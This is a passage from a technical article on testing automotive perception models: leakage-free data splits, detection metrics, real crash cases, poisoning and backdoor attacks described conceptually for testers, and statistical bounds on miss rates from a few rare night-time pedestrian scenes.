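# Testing automotive perception models on rare dangerous scenes and adversarially injected data

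## What automotive perception models do and how they are tested

An automotive perception model is a machine-learned model that turns signals from a vehicle's sensors into a description of the objects, lanes, signs and free space around it. Driverless taxis and driver-assistance functions such as automatic emergency braking depend on these models. Before a model goes into vehicles, engineers run it on recorded and simulated driving and compare its output with the correct answers, which human annotators usually supply. These tests tend to miss two kinds of failure. A model may fail in dangerous scenes so rare that the test data contains only a handful of them. It may also fail because an attacker has put false data into its training data or its sensor signals.

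### From one frame to the brakes

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) divides the processing of a frame, the sensor data from one moment, into four stages. In the first, sensors collect the data. Cameras give detailed images but need light. LiDAR times laser pulses to produce a cloud of points with accurate distances, but the points are sparse at long range. Radar measures range and speed in almost any weather, but at low resolution. In the second stage, software filters, synchronises and aligns these data streams, and often fuses them. In the third, learned models and hand-written rules detect objects, classify them, track them from frame to frame and predict their movement. The fourth stage outputs a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a velocity.

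The planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path, works from this list, and the control units turn the path into steering, throttle and braking. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on perception, this chain is built on the assumption that each module receives correct output from the one before. If a pedestrian is missing from the list, nothing on it will cause the planner to slow down for them. Some designs have another way to detect the pedestrian. The LiDAR-based pipeline in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) also builds a grid of free and occupied space for collision checks, so a person the detector misses might still appear there as an obstacle.

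A late detection can be as bad as none. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, use a simple formula for the distance a vehicle needs to stop:

d = s·r / 3.6 + s² / (250·f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction of the road. At 30 mph (48.29 km/h) and a reaction time of one second, d is 25.84 metres on dry asphalt (f = 0.75) and 50.72 metres on wet (f = 0.25). The first term grows by 13.4 metres for every additional second before the model reports the object. The original example used a stop sign, but the same calculation applies to a person. The opposite error, a false alarm, can make the vehicle brake hard for no reason.

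Real failures often involve more than a missed detection. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle travelling at 39 mph hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. Its classification then kept changing between "other", vehicle and bicycle. Each change discarded her tracking history, so the software predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the vehicle's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, stopping in time would have required harder braking than the design allowed, and the software delayed braking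 for another second as a precaution against false alarms.

The system would have passed a test that measured only whether it detected an object. But it never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB still found that the probable cause was the human operator, who was looking at her phone, and that Uber's poor safety culture contributed.

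Planner tests that skip perception cannot reveal perception errors. *Patronus* (2026), a driving system that runs in simulation, reads the position of every object directly from the simulator, including a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck. Its developers therefore treat their scores as an upper bound on what the planner could do with real sensors.

### The operational design domain and a running example

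A perception model has to work only within the system's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to function. The standard definition, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces, includes restrictions of environment, geography and time of day. Uber's domain in Tempe consisted of mapped routes at up to 45 mph and excluded highways, heavy rain and snow, but it had no restriction on lighting. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin have a lighting restriction in effect, since the service closes at 11 p.m. Potter's *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* quotes Musk's explanation that pets are hard to see in the dark.

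Regulators have begun to require such a statement. A UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, according to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026). The March draft requires manufacturers to describe the geographic limits, roads, weather, lighting and other traffic for which they built the system, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Testers can also use this description as a list of what the test data must contain.

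Suppose a pedestrian detector is designed for city streets by day and night. Its developers have 1,000 drives from five cities, where each drive is one continuous recording. In 12 of those drives, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle at night. These 12 drives form a slice, a subset of the data that shares a condition. They are also safety-critical scenes, meaning that a perception error in one of them could plausibly lead to a crash.

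The numbers in the running example are invented, but similar scenes do happen. On the morning of 23 January 2026, a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica and was struck by a driverless Waymo, suffering minor injuries. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the system detected the child as soon as the child began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. If that account is right, the detector made no mistake, since none of its sensors could see through the SUV. Whether the car should have been going slower is still an open question, and the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into it with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The fair test for the detector in the running example is therefore how soon it reports the pedestrian once some part of the person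 is visible.

Darkness makes this harder. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US crash-testing body, drove vans and heavy pickups toward pedestrian dummies, and the weaker systems failed to slow enough in most of the night trials (IIHS, 2026). In some daylight runs, a child dummy "disappeared" from detection as the vehicle came closer. In November 2026 the federal regulator, NHTSA, proposed delaying its braking rule for new cars by two years. Its *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites trouble in high-speed and low-light tests. Both sets of tests measured whole vehicles, so neither isolates the perception model.

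### Scoring the detections

To score a detector, annotators draw a box around every pedestrian in the test frames. The detector draws its own boxes and gives each one a confidence score. A predicted box seldom fits the true one exactly, so testers measure the overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the predicted box is the same size but sits 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, which gives an IoU of 0.6.

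The overlap required for a correct detection is set by convention. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, cite thresholds of 0.5 in the Pascal VOC benchmark and 0.7 in KITTI, a driving benchmark, with adjustments for the class of object. The shifted box is a correct detection at 0.5, but at 0.7 it is a false alarm and the pedestrian counts as missed.

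Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and the miss rate is 1 minus recall. In a test with four real pedestrians, a detector might draw five boxes with confidences of 0.95 (correct), 0.90 (correct), 0.70 (false), 0.60 (correct) and 0.30 (false). All three measures depend on the minimum confidence the tester requires to count a box.

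| Minimum confidence | Boxes kept | Correct | Precision | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Average precision combines the results at all possible confidence thresholds into one number. The tester goes down the list from the most to the least confident box, notes the precision at each correct box (1, 1 and 0.75), adds zero for the pedestrian the detector missed, and divides the sum by the number of real pedestrians, which gives 2.75 / 4, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of this figure over all object classes. If the same model scored 0.91 on cars, its mAP over the two classes would be 0.80. Some benchmarks also average over several IoU thresholds.

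All these scores weight every miss equally, whether the person is far away on the pavement or about to step in front of the car. Volk and colleagues therefore work out which undetected objects would come within an unsafe distance of the vehicle, estimate the speed of impact, and multiply the score by a penalty factor that runs from 0.9 for a collision with almost no effect to 0 for a probable death. The idea is sound, but the factors in between, such as 0.75 for a risk of minor injury and 0.5 for a serious one, are a matter of judgement. A tester who does not want to defend such weights can instead report the miss rate separately for each slice.

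### Training, validation and test sets

Engineers divide their data into three parts, because a model's score on examples it was trained on means little. The model learns from the training set. Engineers use the validation set to compare versions, decide when to stop training and set the minimum confidence. They keep the test set for a final measurement, because every choice they make using a set of data biases the result on that set in the model's favour.

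With rare scenes a single division wastes most of the evidence. If the developers put 150 of the 1,000 drives into the test set at random, they can expect about two of the 12 night scenes there. Cross-validation gets round this by testing on every drive in turn. In its usual form, k-fold cross-validation, the steps for k = 5 are these:

1. Divide the 1,000 drives into five folds of 200.
2. Set the first fold aside and train a fresh model on the other 800 drives, using some of them for validation.
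3. Run that model on the first fold and record its hits, misses and false alarms.
4. Do the same for each of the other four folds, with a fresh model every time.
5. Combine the results, and report how far the folds differ.

Each of the 12 scenes now tests a model that did not train on it, but this requires training five models. The one that goes into the vehicle is usually a sixth, trained on all the data, so the result describes the training method more than the finished model. If the developers fill the folds at random, there is roughly a one in three chance that at least one fold contains none of the 12 scenes, so they would do better to spread those scenes deliberately. They must also keep each drive within a single fold. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so splitting a drive causes what engineers call leakage, where the model looks better than it is because it trained on near-copies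 of the test frames.

Engineers also use "cross-validation" to mean comparing one sensor with another, for instance to see whether the radar detects an object that appears in the camera image. Calling this a "cross-check" helps avoid confusing the two meanings.

### Where false data can enter

An attacker can inject false data in two places, the training set and the live sensors. Gupta and Passerone list the model itself as a third target, but altering its stored parameters directly requires no false data.

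Poisoning is interference with a model's training set. In the survey's notation, the developers believe they are training on a data set D but are actually training on D′ = D ∪ Δ, where Δ holds the injected, altered or mislabelled examples. The attacker can introduce only a limited number of these, |Δ| ≤ ε, and must keep D′ similar enough to D to pass the developers' checks. Some attackers want to make the model worse overall, which usually takes broad access to the data. Others want to cause errors on particular inputs or on one subgroup, and a few well-chosen examples can be enough. A backdoor is a special case in which the model learns to misbehave only when a certain pattern or object, the trigger, is present.

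An attacker who targets the live sensors manipulates the model's input and leaves the model itself intact. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes a detector overlook or misclassify an object. Spoofing physically causes a sensor to produce false readings, for example by directing light at a LiDAR unit so that it registers an obstacle that isn't there.

| Attack | Where false data enters | What the attacker controls | When the error appears |
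|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training set | Some training examples, their labels, or both | On whatever inputs the attacker aimed at |
| Backdoor | Training set, then the live scene | Some training examples, and later the trigger | Only with the trigger present |
| Adversarial patch | Live sensors | The look of a surface in the scene | While the patch is in view |
| Spoofing | Live sensors | A signal that reaches the sensor | While the signal lasts |

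These attacks differ in the capability and access they require. Gupta and Passerone rate the attacker capability needed as low for a printed patch, medium for LiDAR spoofing and medium to high for radar spoofing, while poisoning generally requires privileged access to the data pipeline. However, a poisoned model can go out to a whole fleet, whereas a patch works only where someone has placed it.

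### What an average can hide

Suppose the 1,000 drives show 50,000 pedestrians and the detector misses 2,500 of them, a miss rate of 5 per cent, including all 12 who step out at night, each in a different drive. If the developers fixed the model so that it detected all 12, the overall miss rate would fall to 4.976 per cent, a difference too small to notice in a table of results. A backdoor does not affect the score at all unless its trigger happens to occur in the test drives. Gupta and Passerone point out that poisoning aimed at a subgroup can also leave overall accuracy intact.

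It makes sense to treat rare and planted failures together because, for both, the tester has to name a condition in advance, collect or create independent examples of it, and report the result for that condition alone. Their probabilities differ, since a developer can estimate how often pedestrians step out from behind parked vehicles at night, but an attacker chooses when to trigger a planted failure. A planted failure therefore has no natural frequency that would justify giving it less weight.

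Rarity also makes the attacker's work easier. Twelve false drives added to the 1,000 would make up just over 1 per cent of the collection, but if they all appeared to show a pedestrian stepping out at night, they would make up half of the developers' training and testing data for that scene.

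## Splitting driving data so that test scenes are new to the model

A test score measures how well a perception model handles unfamiliar scenes only if the test scenes are new to the model. Keeping each drive within a single fold removes the most obvious leakage, but the training and test data can still share streets, vehicles and nearly identical images, any of which can also inflate the score.

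### Why a random split of frames fails

The simplest way to divide driving data is to pool all the frames and pick the test frames at random. Suppose a camera saves two frames a second and 20 per cent of the frames go into the test set. For each test frame, the chance that the frames immediately before and after it are both in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. In the other 96 per cent of cases, the model has trained on at least one frame taken half a second away. A pedestrian who takes three seconds to step out from behind a van appears in six frames, and the model will almost certainly have trained on some of them. It could therefore detect all 12 night-time pedestrians in the running example and still be unable to detect one it had not seen in training.

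*Challenges in Designing Datasets and Validation for Autonomous Driving* (2019), by Uřičář, Hurych and colleagues at the car-parts supplier Valeo, describes normal industrial practice at the time. Engineers sampled video frames unsystematically and then split them at random or, at best, so that each part had the same mix of object classes. After testing, they added difficult cases from the test set, or new recordings that resembled them, to the training set, which made the test easier each round. They also often relied on a single split with few examples.

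Splitting by drive keeps neighbouring frames in the same set, but the same route can still appear in both training and test data. Test fleets pass the same buildings, signs and junctions many times, so a new drive may contain little that is new. All the drives from one car also share its camera positions and calibration. Separate recordings can contain near-duplicates, for instance when two cars wait at the same traffic light.

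### How much leakage inflates a score

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, started from a clean split and leaked test images into the training set in stages. They used Cirrus, a Volvo Cars dataset of 6,285 images in seven sequences from different places. They trained an object detector, YOLOv7, on five sequences and tested it on the other two, which held 1,790 images. Then they copied a random 10 per cent of the test images into the training set in place of the same number of training images, and retrained. They repeated this ten times with different random choices, and raised the share of copied test images in steps of 10 per cent until the training set contained the entire test set.

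The detector's mAP rose from 0.486 with no test images leaked into the training set to 0.595 with 10 per cent leaked, 0.701 with 30 per cent and 0.835 with all of them. Nearly a third of the total gain came from the first 10 per cent (179 images). A likely reason is that in a continuous recording, one frame in ten gives most of the other frames a close neighbour in the training set.

The team then used the experiment to check for leakage. If deliberately leaking 10 and then 20 per cent of the test images raises the score by less than 5 per cent at either step, the split probably leaked already. On KITTI, they trained on the first 5,231 labelled images and tested on the remaining 2,250. mAP started at 0.852 and never rose by more than 1.17 per cent in a step. This check is weak on its own, since the score may also barely rise because the test scenes are easy.

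Comparing the images directly gives better evidence. A perceptual hash is a short fingerprint of an image that hardly changes when someone resizes or recolours it. The fewer bits that differ between two fingerprints, the more alike the images look. Cirrus had 47 pairs of training and test images that differed by ten bits or fewer. KITTI had more than 27,000, including 851 pairs with identical fingerprints.

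*Evaluating Train-Test Data Leakage in Automotive Image Datasets* (Babu, Staron and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, extended the count to six public datasets. It found 4,513 pairs of almost identical images in KITTI, affecting about 25 per cent of its test images, and 562 in ZOD, affecting about 5 per cent. The other four datasets, BDD100k, ONCE, Cirrus and SODA10M, had at most three such pairs each. The KITTI total equals the number of pairs that differed by two bits or fewer in the 2024 count, so it seems to describe the team's own 70–30 split of the labelled images. Many researchers split those images themselves, and they should check their own splits for such pairs.

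A perceptual hash will usually fail to match footage of the same street filmed in the opposite direction or in the rain, so a low duplicate count does not show that the test places are new.

### Building grouped folds

In grouped cross-validation, developers assign whole groups of related recordings to folds. They would split the 1,000 drives in the running example as follows.

1. **Choose the unit.** This is whatever must be new to the model in the test, such as a drive, a street, a city, a period or a vehicle. Suppose the developers choose the street.
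2. **Form the groups.** Drives that share a street go into the same group. In a dense city this can chain drives together until nearly everything is in one group, and the developers then have to cut drives at the borders between areas.
3. **Balance the conditions.** Each fold needs a similar mix of weather, lighting and road types, and the rarest scenes should go in first. If four of the 12 night scenes come from one street, those four must stay together, and the other folds may get only one or two each.
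4. **Check for duplicates.** The developers compare fingerprints and positions across the folds, and merge any groups that turn out to overlap.
5. **Freeze a final test set.** Before training anything, they set some groups aside and leave them alone until the design is finished. They check all new recordings against this set before adding them to the training data.

The fourth step can produce a number to report. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of data-centre hardware, defines the leakage rate as the share of test images that have a near-duplicate in the training set:

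L = (test images with a near-duplicate in training) / (all test images)

One method groups images whose 64-bit fingerprints differ from that of a central image by at most six bits. The leakage rate is 0.75 for a random split of the images and 0 for the grouped split.

Developers who split data by area can also leave a buffer between the areas. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which introduced the KITScenes dataset, kept test scenes at least 50 metres from all other scenes and training scenes at least 40 metres from validation scenes. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) found, in simulations with spatial data, that methods with such buffers gave some of the best estimates of a model's performance.

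The choice of unit matters most, because it determines what the score describes.

| What testers hold out | What training and test data may still share | What the score describes |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames | Almost everything | Mostly memory |
| Whole drives | Streets, cities, vehicles | New trips on familiar streets |
| Places | Cities, vehicles, seasons | New streets in a familiar city |
| Cities | Vehicles, sometimes traffic rules | Launch in a new city |
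| A later period | Streets, vehicles | Continued service as traffic and roads change |
| A vehicle or sensor set | Streets, cities | Transfer to a new vehicle |

Developers can combine these units, for instance by testing on new streets filmed by a new vehicle. They can also split the data by supplier, which helps expose poisoned contributions.

Splitting driving data by city often changes other conditions besides the streets, such as traffic rules. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a driving model called SparseDrive, trained only on Boston, had an average path error of 0.61 metres there and between 1.06 and 1.32 metres in three districts of Singapore. But traffic in Singapore keeps to the left, so the result doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliar streets from that of an unfamiliar traffic rule. *CityGen* (2026) reverses the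 test, training in Singapore and testing in Boston, and covers object detection as well as planning.

### What happened when mapping models met new places

The best-known evidence on places shared by training and test data comes from online mapping, in which a model draws the lane dividers, road boundaries and pedestrian crossings around the vehicle from its current sensor data. Road layouts rarely change, so a model that recognises a place can reproduce the map it learned there. Lilja, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, measured how often this is possible in the two main datasets. nuScenes has 1,000 short drives from Boston and Singapore, and Argoverse 2 has 1,000 from six US cities. In the original nuScenes split, 79.4 per cent of validation samples and 85.5 per cent of test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2 the shares were 45.0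 and 41.9 per cent.

The original splits divided the drives by time, mainly for work on moving objects, so that the same car in the same position would not appear in both the training and test data. However, the same roads could still appear in both.

Lilja and colleagues drew new regions by hand so that the training, validation and test sets had a similar mix of neighbourhoods and, in nuScenes, of weather and times of day. The nuScenes drives overlapped so much that the team had to cut some at region borders. The share of test samples within 5 metres of a training sample fell to 1.1 per cent in nuScenes and to zero in Argoverse 2. The team then retrained existing models on the new split, and separately on folds divided by city. They scored the models by mAP, from 0 to 100, which counts a predicted line as correct if it lies within 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres of the true one, depending on the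 threshold.

| Dataset and model | Original split | Disjoint areas | Mean of city folds | Each city fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, VectorMapNet | 54.8 | 18.2 | 8.7 | 7.3, 10.1 |
| nuScenes, MapTR | 59.9 | 19.7 | 14.9 | 15.0, 14.9 |
| nuScenes, MapTRv2 | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 | 21.8, 20.9 |
| nuScenes, StreamMapNet | 74.4 | 27.9 | 21.3 | 19.3, 23.2 |
| Argoverse 2, VectorMapNet | 42.0 | 32.9 | 24.0 | 21.1, 25.3, 25.7 |
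| Argoverse 2, MapTR | 62.1 | 48.2 | 41.8 | 37.9, 44.5, 43.0 |
| Argoverse 2, MapTRv2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 | 40.5, 48.8, 47.2 |
| Argoverse 2, StreamMapNet | 60.8 | 52.6 | 46.6 | 42.3, 50.1, 47.4 |

On nuScenes, MapTRv2 lost 46.5 of its 72.7 points. The losses on Argoverse 2 were much smaller, which fits that dataset's lower overlap and wider range of cities.

Results vary enough between folds that relying on one split is risky. On nuScenes, MapTRv2 beats StreamMapNet by 2.5 points in one fold and loses by 2.3 in the other, so a developer who tested on only one fold might have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion. Both nuScenes folds also train on Boston and at least one district of Singapore, then test on the remaining districts, so the test scenes are less new to the model than the name "city folds" suggests.

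The original and disjoint test sets contain different scenes, so some of the drop could come from harder roads. But two other observations suggest that the models memorized roads. Models trained on the original split drew road edges that were completely hidden from the cameras, even though they used images from a single moment. The team also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many nuScenes frames from the same drives, with about the same number of training steps. Its test score rose from 72.7 to 87.5 on the original split, but only from 26.2 to 26.9 on the disjoint split.

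Adding new places to the training data helped more. In the appendix to the 2023 preprint *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, the team added the validation areas to the training set, making it about a fifth larger, and MapTRv2's test score on new areas rose from 26.2 to 28.7. To check whether the cut drives still leaked, they removed every test sample within 60 metres of a training sample, which changed the score only from 26.2 to 25.8.

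Leakage affected design decisions as well as scores. MapTR's developers had compared several methods for converting camera images into a view from above and chosen one called GKT. In the new comparison, GKT beat BEVFormer by 1.0 point on the original nuScenes split but lost to it by 1.6 on the disjoint one. Lilja and colleagues consider these gaps too small to name a winner. Extra training on depth had appeared to improve MapTRv2 by 3.2 points, but on disjoint areas it added 0.6 in nuScenes and nothing in Argoverse 2. The overall ranking of the models stayed largely the same, so the original split was misleading mainly about how well the models performed and how much some of their components helped.

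### Places, road shapes and moving objects

Mapping researchers have adopted disjoint splits only gradually. *Polymap* (2025) noted that most methods, including *DAMap* (2025), still used the original nuScenes split. *SDTagNet* (2025) instead used the disjoint split by Lilja and colleagues, and *MapLightning* (2026) made it the default. *Mapping like a Skeptic* (2025) and *D2HDMap* (2026) used a different disjoint split, published with StreamMapNet. Some papers report results on both the original and a disjoint split. *ReSMap* (2026) does this, putting the original-split results in an appendix with a warning that they may overestimate generalisation.

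Reporting scores on both the original split and a geographically disjoint one can be informative. *AerialFusionMapNet* (2026), which adds aerial images to the vehicle's own sensors, scored 84.4 on the original split and 54.7 on a disjoint one. It scored 54.0 on the validation samples in the original split that lay outside the training area. The two tests on new places gave nearly the same score, at least for maps 60 metres long.

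A new place usually has new road shapes too. To separate the two effects, Hubbertz, Han and Meisen (2026), in *Failure Modes for Deep Learning-Based Online Mapping*, divided the validation samples into those within 5 metres of a training sample and those farther away, then matched the groups so that their road shapes were equally familiar. On the original nuScenes split, the typical error was still higher in the distant group, by about 25 per cent for MapTRv2 and 57 per cent for MapQR. So the models do memorise particular places, but across all the samples MapTRv2's errors were more closely related to unfamiliar road shapes than to distance. Some of the fall that Lilja and colleagues measured is therefore probably due to a lack of variety in the training roads.

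It is less clear whether a pedestrian detector needs to be tested in new places. *Polymap* and *MapLightning* both argue that shared places matter little for detecting objects, since different cars and people use the same road on different days. This is reasonable, but *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) provides some evidence against it. When SparseDrive was retrained on a nuScenes split with separate training and test areas, its detection mAP fell from 0.418 to 0.328, and its mapping score also fell. The model learns both tasks together and the test scenes differ between the splits, so this one result cannot show how much a separate detector would lose. Developers can find out with little effort by scoring their own detector on both kinds of split.

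In NAVSIM, a benchmark for models that plan a path directly from sensor data, 89.6 per cent of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. In their main experiment, Poh and colleagues trained each model once on the original split and once on a split that kept training and test places separate. They tested both versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had trained on, so differences between test scenes could not affect the comparison. The versions that had never trained on those places scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower out of 100. A baseline without sensors, which cannot recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. For the most affected model, the gap was 6.9 points where a training drive from the original split had passed and 0.7 points elsewhere.

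In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) concluded that models do not overfit to locations. They removed Pittsburgh from the training data and saw no drop for one planner on a version of NAVSIM that partly uses re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues repeated the test with two other planners on the original recordings and found a drop of about 11 points in Pittsburgh. The sensor-free baseline also lost 3.3 points there, so memorization of locations does not explain the whole drop. It is not yet known whether the effect also occurs with re-rendered scenes.

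In the other experiment, Löwens and colleagues replaced a planner's camera images with stored features from earlier drives at the same spot. The planner scored 91.1 with the stored features, 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither. This result is more worrying for anyone testing perception, because it shows that a planner can do well on this benchmark without seeing any of the traffic in front of it.

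### What practitioners report

Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten engineers from two perception teams at one carmaker. All ten could explain leakage, but the machine-learning staff described it as a fault in splitting data, while designers and verification engineers were more concerned with whether the data represented every scenario. The six people who built datasets and models had all encountered it. One had pooled images from several vehicles and divided them 70–30 at random. Another had data from drives through the same location in different directions and described it as "semantically the same, but not in image space". A verification engineer blamed constant re-splitting, which left no valid test set.

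Often the first sign was a score that looked too good. One engineer became suspicious because the model did unexpectedly well in scenarios for which the team had little data. A near-perfect result on the 12 night scenes should likewise prompt a search for duplicates. To find duplicates, the interviewees grouped recordings by GPS position and used pre-trained models such as CLIP to compare images, which can match pictures that a simple fingerprint would miss. They also recommended a test set that nobody can alter, and one wanted it to come from entirely different locations.

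Engineers who had encountered leakage in industry said they caught it in feasibility studies or pilots, well before production. This is only mildly reassuring, because they could report only the leaks they noticed, and the sample is small and comes from a single company. The interviews do suggest that prevention depends more on experienced individuals than on fixed rules, so a written splitting procedure is worth having.

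### Letting the intended use decide

Some perception models are tested more fairly on familiar places than on new ones. A robotaxi service confined to one mapped city will spend nearly all its time on streets its developers have already recorded. If its perception model performs better there because it has learned those streets, passengers benefit. Holding out whole districts would then measure performance in a situation the service is designed to avoid.

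Ecologists have had the same argument about maps of forests and species. In *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) simulated mapping forest biomass in the Amazon. Random splits overestimated the model's performance when the training points were clustered, while holding out whole blocks underestimated it when the points were spread evenly over the area to be mapped. They recommend choosing folds so that the distances from test points to training points resemble the distances from the places where the model will be used to the training points. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) likewise argues that the validation procedure should reflect the application.

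*Estimating the Prediction Performance of Spatial Models via Spatial k-Fold Cross Validation* (2020) proposes reporting a model's performance at several distances from the training data. Developers can then weight the results by how much driving they expect at each distance. Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 5 per cent of pedestrians on familiar streets and 9 per cent on new ones. If a service does 90 per cent of its driving on familiar streets, the expected miss rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 9, or 5.4 per cent. If it expands into districts where no data was recorded, the expected miss rate there is 9 per cent.

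Developers of a service that operates in only one city can test on streets that appear in the training data, but they should still hold out whole drives, preferably from a later period than the training data, because the service will meet new pedestrians and traffic. They should also test places that have changed. In one NAVSIM scene, the benchmark's map omitted a stretch of drivable road. Models that had trained at that location omitted it too, while models that had not trained there predicted it. A model that has memorised a street could make the same kind of mistake after roadworks. KITScenes sets aside scenes where the road changed after mapping, and a local service could collect its own.

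The main test for the 1,000 drives from five cities depends on where the system will operate. If it will operate only in those cities, the developers should test on later drives there and use held-out streets to check for memorisation. If they plan to enter a sixth city, they should hold out each of the five in turn and report the worst result alongside the mean. But if all 12 night scenes come from two of the cities, three of the five folds will provide no evidence about pedestrians stepping out at night.

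## What a few rare examples can prove

A clean split makes a test fair, but it doesn't add examples. The developers in the running example still have only 12 drives in which a pedestrian steps out at night. A detector that finds all 12 pedestrians could still miss one in five such pedestrians on the road.

### Spreading twelve drives over five folds

In a random split, each of the five folds gets 2.4 of the 12 night drives on average. Each fold has about a 7 per cent chance (0.8¹²) of getting none, so the chance that at least one of the five has no night scene is about one in three.

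Developers can reduce this risk by using stratified grouped folds, which spread the groups with rare scenes as evenly as possible. If no two of the 12 drives share a street, two folds get three drives each and the other three get two each.

Spreading the 12 night scenes across the folds makes the folds more even but adds no evidence. A fold with two night scenes can only have a miss rate of 0, 50 or 100 per cent, so differences between folds are mostly chance. Each model also trains on only nine or ten of the scenes. If all 12 come from one street, grouping scenes by location puts them all in one fold, and the model tested on them has trained on no scenes of a pedestrian stepping out at night.

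### The bound for zero misses

Suppose the detector passes a scene if it reports the pedestrian within half a second of some part of the person becoming visible. Let p be the probability that it fails in a new scene of this kind. If the scenes are independent, the probability of passing n of them in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the largest p that would still produce such a clean run 5 per cent of the time:

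(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent scenes, all passed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

When a model passes all n scenes and n is large, the upper bound on its miss rate is close to 3/n. One miss in 12 scenes raises the bound to 34 per cent. To show a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs 2,995 scenes with no misses, or 4,742 if one miss is allowed. Since night step-outs occur in 12 of every 1,000 drives, collecting even 2,995 scenes would take about 250,000 drives.

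The 95 per cent describes the test procedure. A detector that misses 22 per cent of these pedestrians would pass a 12-scene test about one time in 20. Passing does not mean a detector has a 95 per cent chance of missing fewer than 22 per cent.

Bayesian statistics allows statements of that kind, but the tester must assume, before the test, how likely each miss rate is. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), a review funded by the car-parts supplier Continental, compares two such assumptions. One treats all failure rates as equally likely, and the other, Jeffreys' prior, gives more weight to rates near zero. For a bound of 1 in 1,000, choosing Jeffreys' prior reduces the requirement from about 3,000 clean scenes to about 1,900, without any new evidence about the detector. The review concludes that switching to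 Bayesian methods does not in itself justify less testing.

### Why more frames add little

If each pedestrian appears in six frames, the 12 drives contain 72 frames. Treating these as independent successes would lower the bound from 22 to 4 per cent. Saving 30 frames a second instead of two would give 1,080 frames and lower the bound to 0.3 per cent, even though the detector would have been tested on the same 12 people.

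The effective sample size is the number of independent results that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. For N frames, with m frames per drive and a correlation ρ between the results of any two frames from the same drive, it is

n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The denominator is the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of the average. If ρ is 0.9, both 72 frames and 1,080 frames are equivalent to about 13 independent ones.

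When the detector succeeds in every frame, the results do not vary, so the developers cannot estimate ρ from them. It is safer to count each drive once, though even the drives may not be independent. If four of the 12 come from the same street, with the same parked vans and street lamps, a cautious tester would count nine examples instead of 12, which raises the bound to 28 per cent.

### What cross-validation estimates

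Under cross-validation, the 12 results come from five different models, and the developers usually ship a sixth. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish the error of the model trained on the data at hand from the average error of models trained on many other data sets of the same size from the same source. A company about to ship a detector wants to know that detector's error, but cross-validation is better at estimating the average.

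They prove this for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed noise. Suppose two data sets have the same inputs but different random noise in their labels. Cross-validation on the first data set then gives as much information about the model trained on the second as about the model trained on the first. As the data set and the number of input variables grow together, the correlation between the cross-validation estimate and the error of the model actually trained falls to zero.

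The proof does not cover neural networks. In the team's simulations with logistic regression, a simple classification method, the estimate tracked the error of the particular model, but only weakly. Developers still need the frozen test set to measure the model they ship, and the test result no longer applies directly if they retrain the model afterwards.

### Why the error bars are too narrow

The usual way to put an error bar on a cross-validation result is to take the standard deviation of the individual errors and divide it by √n. This assumes that the errors are independent, but each example helps to train the models that the developers test on the other folds. Bates and colleagues write the true variance of the average error over n examples and K folds as

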